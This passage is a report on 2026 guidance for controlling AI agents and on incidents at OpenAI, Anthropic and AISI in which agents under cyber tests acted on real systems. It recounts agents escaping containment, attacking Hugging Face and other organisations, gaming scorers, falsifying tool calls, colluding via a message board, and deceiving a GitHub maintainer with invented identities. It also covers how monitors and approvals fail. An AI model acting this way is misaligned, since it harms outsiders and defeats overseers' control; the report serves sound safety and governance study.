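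Until methods and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put resilience, reversibility and containment before efficiency. For example, a company following this advice would choose a slower agent over a faster one if only the slower agent's mistakes could be undone.

The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should consider whether they could drop a repetitive process instead of automating it. This advice is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document, where the agencies note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and describe controls for high-stakes actions. They probably expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than the guidance recommends.

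### Guidance from Singapore, Canada and the United States

Singapore launched a framework for companies in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which developed the framework, revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

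IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's action-space, the actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides for itself how to act. An organisation can restrict either one, for example by letting an agent search all files freely but change none of them, or by letting it change files only after a person approves each step.

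The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2026 for federal departments, adds two principles to the government's existing rules on generative AI. The first, bounded autonomy, means setting tight, explicit limits on an agent's data, tools, permissions and scope. The second, recoverability, means that staff can pause or stop an agent and quickly return it to a safe state.

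Researchers and companies worked on the subject at a meeting in Singapore the same month. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose lead writers include Casper and Mindermann (2026), reports the results. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, in a personal capacity, so the document does not bind their governments or employers. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, four of which concern agents in operation: runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight.

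The following table compares what these documents ask of organisations.

| | ASD and partners | IMDA | Government of Canada | Casper and Mindermann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Least privilege, with a new check at each request | Least privilege, and no more rights than the person who authorises the agent | Read-only by default where possible, with editing rights only for the step that needs them | Least privilege |
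| Human approval | Before high-impact actions | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and when behaviour is unusual | Before changes to a system, unless the impact is low and easy to reverse | At set points, with fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable |
| Monitoring | All operations, using several independent monitors | Alerts with a set response to each, and checks on human reviewers | Logs the agent can't change, spot checks and comparison with manual work | Continuous checks for drift, independent of the agent |
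| Shutdown | Interruption during a task and automatic loss of permissions | Ways to halt agents and take them offline | A kill switch outside the agent | Graduated controls that the agent can't tamper with |
| Recovery | Return to a version known to work | Fallback systems and staff who can still do the work | Undo functions where feasible and a recovery plan | Reversal of the agent's effects by whoever controls its environment |

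*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute, NIST, describes what organisations do not yet know how to monitor, but does not prescribe controls. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 by CAISI, part of NIST.

### Limits on what an agent can touch

All the guidance favours narrow permissions, but IMDA is clearest about how to enforce them. It prefers limits built into the system to instructions in a prompt. If an agent should not use a tool, the organisation should make that tool unavailable to it. If the agent must follow a fixed procedure, the software should enforce the order of steps. Such limits would have helped Lemkin, who had only an instruction to protect him.

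IMDA also recommends that people not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. This would stop a junior employee from using an agent to read the directors' files, an example of the confused deputy problem. The recommendation is harder to apply when one agent works for several people with different permissions, or creates other agents to do parts of its task. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems handle such cases badly.

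Companies are reluctant to restrict access because agents are often more useful when they can see more. One IMDA case study describes Stability Solutions, which has 26 agents working around the clock across almost all its functions. The company gives them as much information as possible so that they can, for example, warn engineers when a planned upgrade clashes with a marketing campaign. It applies stricter limits to an agent that talks to outsiders. This reasoning is understandable, but an internal agent can also make mistakes or read a document that contains a planted instruction.

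Even a narrow list of permissions may allow more than its designer realises. The Canadian guide gives the hypothetical example of an agent that drafts replies to service requests. It has no permission to close a request, but in some ticketing systems a reply or a change of routing closes the request automatically, and the agent triggers such closures during a busy period. In the version the guide presents as good practice, monitoring catches the problem and staff reopen the cases with a procedure they have already tested.

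### Monitoring an agent over time

An agent may behave differently months after an organisation approved it, because it has stored false information in its memory or because the tools and data around it have changed. Runtime assurance means checking that the agent still has the properties for which the organisation approved it. Casper and Mindermann recommend validating information before it enters long-term memory, keeping earlier versions of that memory so it can be restored, and isolating each session from the next. The monitor must be independent of the agent, because an agent whose behaviour has changed may also report wrongly on itself.

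Legibility means that people can understand what an agent did and why. A complete log does not guarantee this, since it may contain thousands of tool calls but no clear account of the plan behind them. Casper and Mindermann describe a proposal to combine a summary of the plan with records of each tool's inputs and outputs and signs of whether the agent followed the organisation's policies. The tool records let a reviewer check the agent's own explanation, which may be wrong, against what happened.

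Continuous monitoring is difficult in practice. Rao and colleagues divide it into six parts: whether a system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service, how it affects the people who use it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has. They found that validated methods and common terminology were still at an early stage. Participants reported difficulties with detecting drift, combining logs from different systems and identifying deceptive behaviour, and had not settled how often to monitor or how much a person needs to check. An organisation that follows all the advice on monitoring may still not know how many problems it is missing.

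### Stopping an agent and undoing its actions

Both the Canadian guide and the Singapore Consensus call for an off switch outside the agent. If the agent had to carry out the command to stop, a fault or a planted instruction could keep it from stopping. ASD and its partners ask for a way to interrupt agents during a task but are less specific about where that control should be.

Switching an agent off completely may cause problems, for example if it has booked only half of a journey. Casper and Mindermann therefore describe a graduated response from IBM's AGENTSAFE framework. An operator can slow down the agent's tool calls, block its access to sensitive resources or, in a critical case, shut it down permanently. Operators may also be able to redirect an agent without abandoning its work.

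None of this reverses what the agent has already done. Google Cloud has proposed grouping an agent's actions so that an operator can undo each group as a unit. That works for edits to a file, but many actions affect other people. In August 2026 an Australian news report described an AI assistant that got its user into gym classes by changing bookings without approval. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal, GovTech Review reported in *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026).

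The Canadian guide also covers what to do when the person responsible for an agent changes jobs, which the others mostly leave out. It tells departments to pause, reassign or deactivate that person's agents unless someone else formally takes them over. Departments should also remove an agent's access when they no longer need it. Casper and Mindermann leave the retirement of agents to future work.

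They also acknowledge a more serious gap. Their controls deal with agents that malfunction or that someone has compromised or misused, but not with an agent that works exactly as its engineers built it and effectively pursues a misaligned goal. Narrow permissions and an external off switch should still limit the damage such an agent can do, but the companion report does not examine whether they would be enough.

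### The guidance applied to a purchasing agent

Under the five-country guidance, a manufacturer that wants an agent to reorder workshop supplies would first consider whether it needs one. If it always buys the same gloves when stock falls below 50 pairs, a simple program can place the order. An agent makes more sense if the job involves comparing suppliers, reading their emails and finding substitutes for missing items.

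The company then works out what could go wrong. A supplier's email might contain a planted instruction, an attacker might take over the tool that searches catalogues, or the agent might misunderstand its goal. If the company tells it only to minimise costs, it might order cheaper gloves that don't protect against the chemicals in use. The instructions should therefore specify acceptable products and approved suppliers, and forbid the agent from adding suppliers, changing bank details or splitting a large order to stay below a spending limit.

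The next step is to set the agent's identity and access. The agent gets its own account and can read stock levels, approved catalogues and a mailbox reserved for suppliers. It can prepare an order but not send or pay for it, and it has no access to contracts or the rest of the company's email. The purchasing system checks its permissions at every request, and its credentials expire when the task ends.

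The company could divide the work further by having one agent read suppliers' messages and another prepare orders. A separate check would then compare each order with the purchasing policy. Ordinary software can do most of the checking, since it only has to confirm that the supplier is on the list and the total is within budget.

Before connecting the agent to real suppliers, the company tests it in a sandbox with invented ones. Testers send it false invoices and emails with hidden instructions, make the catalogue tool fail, and try the same tasks with different wording. They also check whether the agent can get round the approval step.

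At first, a buyer approves every order. The approval request lists the supplier, items, price and reason for the purchase, along with anything unusual. The company, not the agent, decides what needs approval. Only people make payments or change a supplier's bank details, because money sent to a fraudster may be impossible to recover.

While the agent works, the company records its tool calls and decisions in a log that the agent can't edit. The company also limits the number of orders per day and compares the agent's stated plans with its actions. An attempt to open a contract, for instance, would automatically suspend the agent's right to prepare orders and alert the buyer. Staff need to know how to stop the agent, cancel its open orders, restore an earlier version and buy supplies by hand in the meantime.

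If the agent works well for several months, the company might let it send small repeat orders to approved suppliers without asking. The company would withdraw this permission after a serious mistake.

With these measures in place, an attacker who took over the catalogue tool in the agencies' procurement scenario could no longer change a contract or approve a payment through the agent. They could still get the agent to prepare a plausible order for something the company doesn't need, and the buyer would have to notice that the order was unnecessary.

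### Whether human approval works

Critics can object that approvals and limits remove the autonomy that makes an agent useful. They can also object that people who approve requests all day stop reading them, so the approvals delay work and add little safety.

The guidance doesn't recommend human approval for every action an agent takes. That would be impractical, because an agent can make hundreds of tool calls for a single task, and 200 approvals at fifteen seconds each would take 50 minutes. Even a shorter list of actions can mean many approvals. ASD and its partners give "network egress", meaning traffic that leaves the organisation's network, as an example of an action that may need human approval. A purchasing agent that compares prices online would constantly need approval unless the company approved a list of websites in advance.

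Organisations can keep much of the benefit by sorting tasks by risk. IMDA describes how the software company Dayos did this for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake could do, whether staff could undo it and whether they could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence costs by replacing its old system.

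This suggests that an agent can still be useful with limits, though the case study gives no error rates. The sorting also depends on Dayos correctly judging which actions staff can undo. Dayos fully automates access requests because it considers them reversible. It can withdraw access that the agent should not have granted, but someone may already have used that access to read information.

Some of the evidence that people approve agents' actions without paying close attention comes from companies that sell agents. Casper and Mindermann cite submissions to a US government consultation in which Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. These companies would benefit from less burdensome rules, but they can observe how people use their products. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit the problem by tiring reviewers out or showing them harmless-looking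 summaries of harmful actions.

Anthropic found that experienced users of its products let agents proceed without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. These users may have moved from checking individual steps to supervising the work as a whole. The figures do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

Clearer approval requests may help people pay attention. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complex commands and any side effects in plain language before a user approves them. This helps users who can't read the commands, but they have to rely on the explanation, which may be misleading if the agent has misunderstood its task or followed a planted instruction.

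IMDA also recommends monitoring the reviewers. If they hardly ever reject or change anything, or respond very quickly, they may be approving without reading. But a low rejection rate could also mean that the agent is performing well. An organisation could check which is true by occasionally inserting a request that a careful reviewer should refuse. The Canadian guide recommends having experts do some of the agent's tasks by hand and comparing the results. This also helps the experts keep the skills they need to spot mistakes. The guide advises departments to plan how much oversight an agent will need and who will have time to provide it.

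It is often better to make approval unnecessary. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, found that its coding agents asked for permission too often, so it let developers run them in sandboxes where the agents could run some commands without asking. The sandbox limits the damage even when nobody is paying attention. People can then concentrate on approving the few actions that affect the outside world and are hard to reverse. The system needs to enforce those approvals, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask, as IMDA warns.

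Graduated autonomy, which reduces approvals as an agent proves reliable, is also sensible but can create false confidence. An agent that oversteps in one task out of a thousand has about an 82% chance of completing 200 tasks without overstepping. By then its reviewers may have relaxed, and the organisation may be ready to give it more freedom. A good record is also weaker evidence once conditions change. IMDA therefore lists a model update as a reason for a new review, and under the Canadian guide, departments should reassess the risks when an agent's tools, data, permissions or scope change.

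## The 2026 incidents in which agents under test acted on real systems

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real companies or people. All the agents were doing cyber exercises, and the testers had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated environment. Anthropic believed its agents were isolated, but they had a working internet connection. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and was not closely monitoring how they used it.

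### OpenAI's test and its limits

OpenAI was running two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers commercially. The other, an internal research model, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the benchmark has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved in OpenAI's internal tests.

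Each run had its own container without a direct connection to the internet. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages through Artifactory, a JFrog program that keeps copies of public packages on an internal server. Artifactory could reach the internet, so the isolation depended heavily on it passing on nothing but packages. Many runs also shared the same Artifactory login.

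### Warning signs from May to early July

On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which linked to files on Google Drive that the agent couldn't open without internet access. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to get online through Artifactory. The attempt failed and left a stray file on the server.

Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and over time the server became a message board. The shared login let the agents write files, so they did not have to exploit any flaw to do this.

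By 26 May, agents had used a vulnerability in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly using information from the board. At about the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed some forbidden internet access. On 26 May, agents in a different run, which had controlled web access, found login tokens exposed online by users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents used the tokens to write to Hugging Face's site, though OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the later intrusion.

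ExploitGym agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory on 26 June. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run could continue.

Agents kept sending so much traffic to Artifactory that it stopped working late on 4 July. While restoring it, responders found that someone had set up an unauthorised account and taken control of the server. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and reported the flaw to JFrog. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and an agent was on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

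OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. That understates the problem, because the responders on 27 June already knew that agents in a hacking test were using an internal server to move around the network. They seem to have treated this as a server fault they could fix rather than a reason to doubt whether the test was safe to run. OpenAI's incident response leaders did not yet understand how important the message board was.

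### The intrusion into Hugging Face

After the restart, the agents built a new message board on Artifactory and used a second, previously unknown flaw in that software to get online. They guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions to their tasks, and from then on tried to cheat on the test by stealing them.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board, where agents in other runs could pick them up. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers first reveal secrets and then run the agents' commands. Less than 13 hours after running their first command there, the agents had administrative access across several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together. On 12 July, they downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from CyberGym, another cyber benchmark. On 13 July, they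 changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed the change for merging, but the change never reached the live service.

OpenAI's August report describes much more extensive access than the first disclosures did. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production "workers", the server programs that process datasets, and took full control of at least one underlying machine. They copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code and staff messaging system.

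Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to a summary of its timeline reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed. A human attacker might have given up after a few hundred failed attempts, but the agents could continue through thousands. The count starts two days before the break-in because the agents first took over an outside server to use as a base. This was an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised.

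### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its security system, which uses language models to separate real threats from noise in security data, flagged it. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. They then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender examining attack commands from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that it could run on its own computers.

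Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and informed law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but does not identify the model behind it.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. It did not yet suspect its agents. On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network. Agents in later runs, including some on a third internal model, were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

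On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, and it had seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, writing that its security team had discovered the activity "internally" (OpenAI, 2026). But according to the August report, the alert came six days after the intrusion had ended and was triggered by activity that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not also acted on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face.

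The agents did less damage than one might expect from the access they gained. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or applications. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently linked to the benchmarks, though they also read some technical records of search queries. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Using credentials that people had exposed online, the agents also got into four accounts on other services. They used one as a relay, stored data in another and only read the remaining two.

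Hugging Face still had to rebuild part of its infrastructure and advise its users to replace their access tokens. The theft was limited mainly because the agents were looking for test answers. An attacker with the same access who wanted to spread malware could have done much more harm.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the three incidents it found, and a fourth came to light in August. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, which designs and helps run such tests for Anthropic.

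According to the prompt, the agent was in a simulation and had no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither company knew that the machines were online. The prompt also didn't specify which systems the agent was allowed to attack, so it didn't rule out targets that the agent found elsewhere.

The earliest case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally cut off its practice target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It recognised that it could no longer finish the task and tried to quit, but the quit command didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. It tried to quit seven more times. Between attempts it looked for other routes and found a stranger's machine, where a password in a file gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials,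 changed settings to make the machine easier to enter and read one person's private information. The run ended when the agent reached its limit on how much text it could process.

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. A real company had almost the same name, and in four runs the agent attacked that company's systems. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a later assessment, Anthropic looked most closely at one of these runs, in which the agent took about 1,800 actions on the practice target before it came across the real company. It then downloaded all the users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted a user's account. Anthropic's July disclosure had mentioned the credentials and the database but not the deletion.

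Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install packages, so that its fictional target would install it. To open an account, the agent needed an email address, and it thought it needed a phone number to get one. It tried and failed to find money for a number, then found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems installed it in that time.

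One of the 15 systems was a security company's scanner. It leaked its login details to the agent, which used them to enter the company's live database. Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. If so, ordinary programmers were lucky to be unaffected, though the isolation did not protect the firm whose scanner leaked. The session timed out while the agent was preparing another malicious package.

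The remaining incident involved an internal research model. Its practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model searched for it by scanning about 9,000 addresses. It broke into a company's application with well-known techniques, then moved through neighbouring systems until it recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

### How Anthropic found its incidents

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed the incidents as they happened, although each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic started its review on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents in 141,006 runs. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not detected the break-ins.

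The review missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered them in August while collecting transcripts for METR's independent investigation. They included the January case, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Its size is reassuring, but its result depends on how well one of Anthropic's own models recognises misconduct by another.

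The failure at Anthropic was technically the simplest of the three, because the agents used an open connection and mostly basic attacks, such as exploiting weak passwords. But it probably affected private individuals more directly than the Hugging Face break-in, because agents read people's chats and deleted an account. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but later concluded that biased reasoning and recklessness in the models had contributed.

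Some commentators suspected that OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures were a stunt to show how powerful their models were, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. This is hard to believe in OpenAI's case, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and published its account before anyone had connected the intrusion with OpenAI. Outsiders have less evidence in Anthropic's case, because Anthropic has not named the affected organisations, though it has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident.

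### AISI's agents on the open internet

When Anthropic published its findings, AISI was already dealing with its own incident. It had been comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI ran the agents in virtual machines that separated them from its other systems, but gave them open internet access, partly so that they could download tools. AISI had not told the agents what they must not do online, and expected them to infer the limit on their behaviour towards outsiders.

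AISI found no unsanctioned action on the live internet in 112 of the runs. In the other 10, which took place between 25 and 28 July, it catalogued 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not all independent events.

That agent searched GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, and found an open-source project that it apparently mistook for part of its task. It proposed a change containing malicious code, then researched the project's maintainers and created false identities to pressure one of them into accepting it. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), gives more detail. The agent wrote to both maintainers under invented names, sent files and hid instructions for AI coding tools in a bug report. When someone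 warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it. It then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong, and thanked that account for its help.

The agent also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. OpenAI's agents had cooperated through an internal server, but these agents used a public website, where AISI could not simply delete the messages itself.

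On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious proposal. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the relevant machines. Later that day, it cut off all users' access to the models under test and briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, Out-Law reported.

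The response to the alert was quick, but the first unsanctioned actions had taken place three days earlier. AISI also got the alert partly by luck, because an agent visiting GitHub over an ordinary connection would have looked much like one downloading a tool.

AISI found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real-world harm. A maintainer refused the malicious code. A member of the public, who was suspicious, ran it in an isolated environment. The agent briefly had access to that environment, but the isolation kept the damage small. AISI acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome. It notified GitHub and other affected parties before publishing its report on 4 August. GitHub suspended the account that the agent had created, according to the law firm Lowenstein, and helped AISI remove what the agents had left behind.

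### The factors AISI named

AISI's summary gives four reasons for the agents' behaviour. The first is persistence. The agent had a difficult goal and kept trying new approaches, some of which involved deceiving people, although nobody had told it to.

AISI also blames the difficulty of the task, which its own mistakes increased. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended scope. But agents also went beyond that scope in some runs with complete instructions, so the faulty prompts can't fully explain the behavior.

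The third factor was that the agents had open internet access and AISI had not designed the monitoring for the test. The security team noticed the odd traffic only afterwards. Monitoring the agents' actions in real time might have blocked the first message to a maintainer. AISI had considered the risk of open access acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

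Lastly, AISI did not instruct the agents to avoid misusing the internet or manipulating people. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. But its April study had found that explicit instructions made unsanctioned behaviour rarer, and its July study had found models breaking the rules they were given.

The longer technical report lists five possible factors, and Out-Law mentions the disabled cyber safeguards as one of the conditions. Willison was surprised that AISI had run the agents with unrestricted network access, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets under those conditions. AISI had already answered this sort of criticism by pointing out that such settings had been common practice in frontier evaluations. That is true of disabling the filters, which OpenAI and Anthropic had also done. It is a weaker defence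 of the open internet access, because both companies had meant to keep their agents offline, and AISI already used finer network controls in its evaluations outside the cyber ranges.

The timing also counts against AISI. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion four days before the first unsanctioned action in AISI's test, and Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations two days before that action.

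### Three different failures of containment

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended internet access | Software packages only | None | Open |
| How the agents got online | By exploiting flaws in the package server | Through a connection left open by mistake | Through the connection AISI gave them |
| What failed | Isolation that did not hold | Isolation that was never in place | Access that nobody watched closely enough |
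| How the tester found out | Alert about attacks on its own network | Search of old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure | Alert about traffic through Tor |
| Time from first known action against outsiders to discovery | About 11 days for the July intrusion | About seven months for the earliest case | Three days |

Only OpenAI's case was an escape, in the sense that the agents got past a working barrier meant to contain them. OpenAI's network controls blocked the agents' direct attempts to connect to the internet, and the agents got out by exploiting a flaw that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about.

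The prompt told Anthropic's agents that they had no internet access, but this was false, and no network barrier blocked them. Some of the agents had to search for a way online, for example by sending traffic through a practice target that happened to have a connection, but that connection was already open. Someone could have discovered the mistake before the test by trying to load a web page from each machine.

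AISI's sandbox was meant to protect AISI's other systems, and it appears to have worked. AISI found no attempt to break out of it or attack those systems. The agents reached GitHub through a connection they had permission to use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's own cases, where internet access was a mistake, with AISI's, where it was deliberate. A stronger sandbox would not have helped AISI unless it had also restricted which websites the agents could reach or what they could do there.

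The term "escape" therefore describes how containment failed, not how badly the agent behaved or how much harm it did. The AISI agent that invented people to deceive a maintainer never escaped, and neither did the Anthropic agent that deleted a stranger's account. All three cases would probably count as control incidents under the definition that NIST, NSA and CISA use.

The same distinction also changes the date of OpenAI's first escape. In May, its agents misused access they already had by using Artifactory as a message board, but later that month they got past a barrier by exploiting a flaw in it to reach the internet. By OpenAI's own account, then, agents had escaped by 26 May, more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face.

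## How the incidents were investigated, August to October 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI established fairly quickly what their agents had done. They took until late October to work out why, and they still disagree on parts of the explanation. Few people had investigated incidents like these before, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent".

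### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts a method from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the pilot's error to the airline's practices. The paper divides the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors, such as the training data, the training method, the standing instructions and the harness, stay the same from task to task. Contextual factors, such as a vague request or a tool with too much access, are specific to the task. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. As the paper uses it, the term does not imply that an agent has a human-like mind.

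In AISI's worst run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a stranger's GitHub project. Whatever in its training made it so persistent would be a system factor, and the open internet connection was a contextual factor. The agent made a cognitive error when it treated the stranger as part of the exercise.

To test such explanations, investigators need complete logs of the inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including the chain of thought. They also need documentation of the system and its recent changes and, in serious cases, access to the same version of the model to rerun the event. For each tool, they need to know what it allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access to it and what errors it returned.

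Public information is rarely enough to determine why an agent misbehaved. In 2025, researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the published advisories whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the email's hidden commands from its user's requests, or had identified the commands and followed them anyway, two faults that require different fixes.

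Logs also have to be kept until someone asks for them. In 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If it had applied the same limit to its test logs, it could not have discovered in August 2026 what an agent had done in January.

No independent investigator in 2026 had everything on this list. Anthropic had its models, logs and training data, but was examining its own product. AISI could run Mythos 5 and read its full chain of thought, but knew little about its training. METR, which OpenAI brought in, got the logs but not the model that had caused most of the damage.

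### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

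OpenAI agreed to seven questions, covering which models were involved, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how they worked together and whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but almost all the data METR saw dated from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the warning signs in May, the later attacks on OpenAI's own network, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or the origin of the behaviour in training. METR could therefore describe what the agents did but not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped the run in June.

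OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in this selection, OpenAI expanded it to about 1,300 transcripts, all with the full chain of thought. METR also received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. It traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that had written them, and estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. METR could not question the internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident.

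METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". According to METR, their main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, and stealing answers was a lesser aim. Many had tasks that could not be solved as set. An estimated 30% to 40% of the benchmark's targets cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability.

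In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified tool calls, so that the log showed one command while the system ran another. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not people, and METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique, though it could not rule out subtler cases. The finding matters for every later investigation because an agent that can falsify tool calls can corrupt the main evidence about its own conduct.

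METR also had far too much material to read, so it gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. In one case, an agent under investigation had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The analysing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysing agent, asked to check, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because other agents on the board had approved the change. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

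OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the basic terms of the engagement. It limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that its wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

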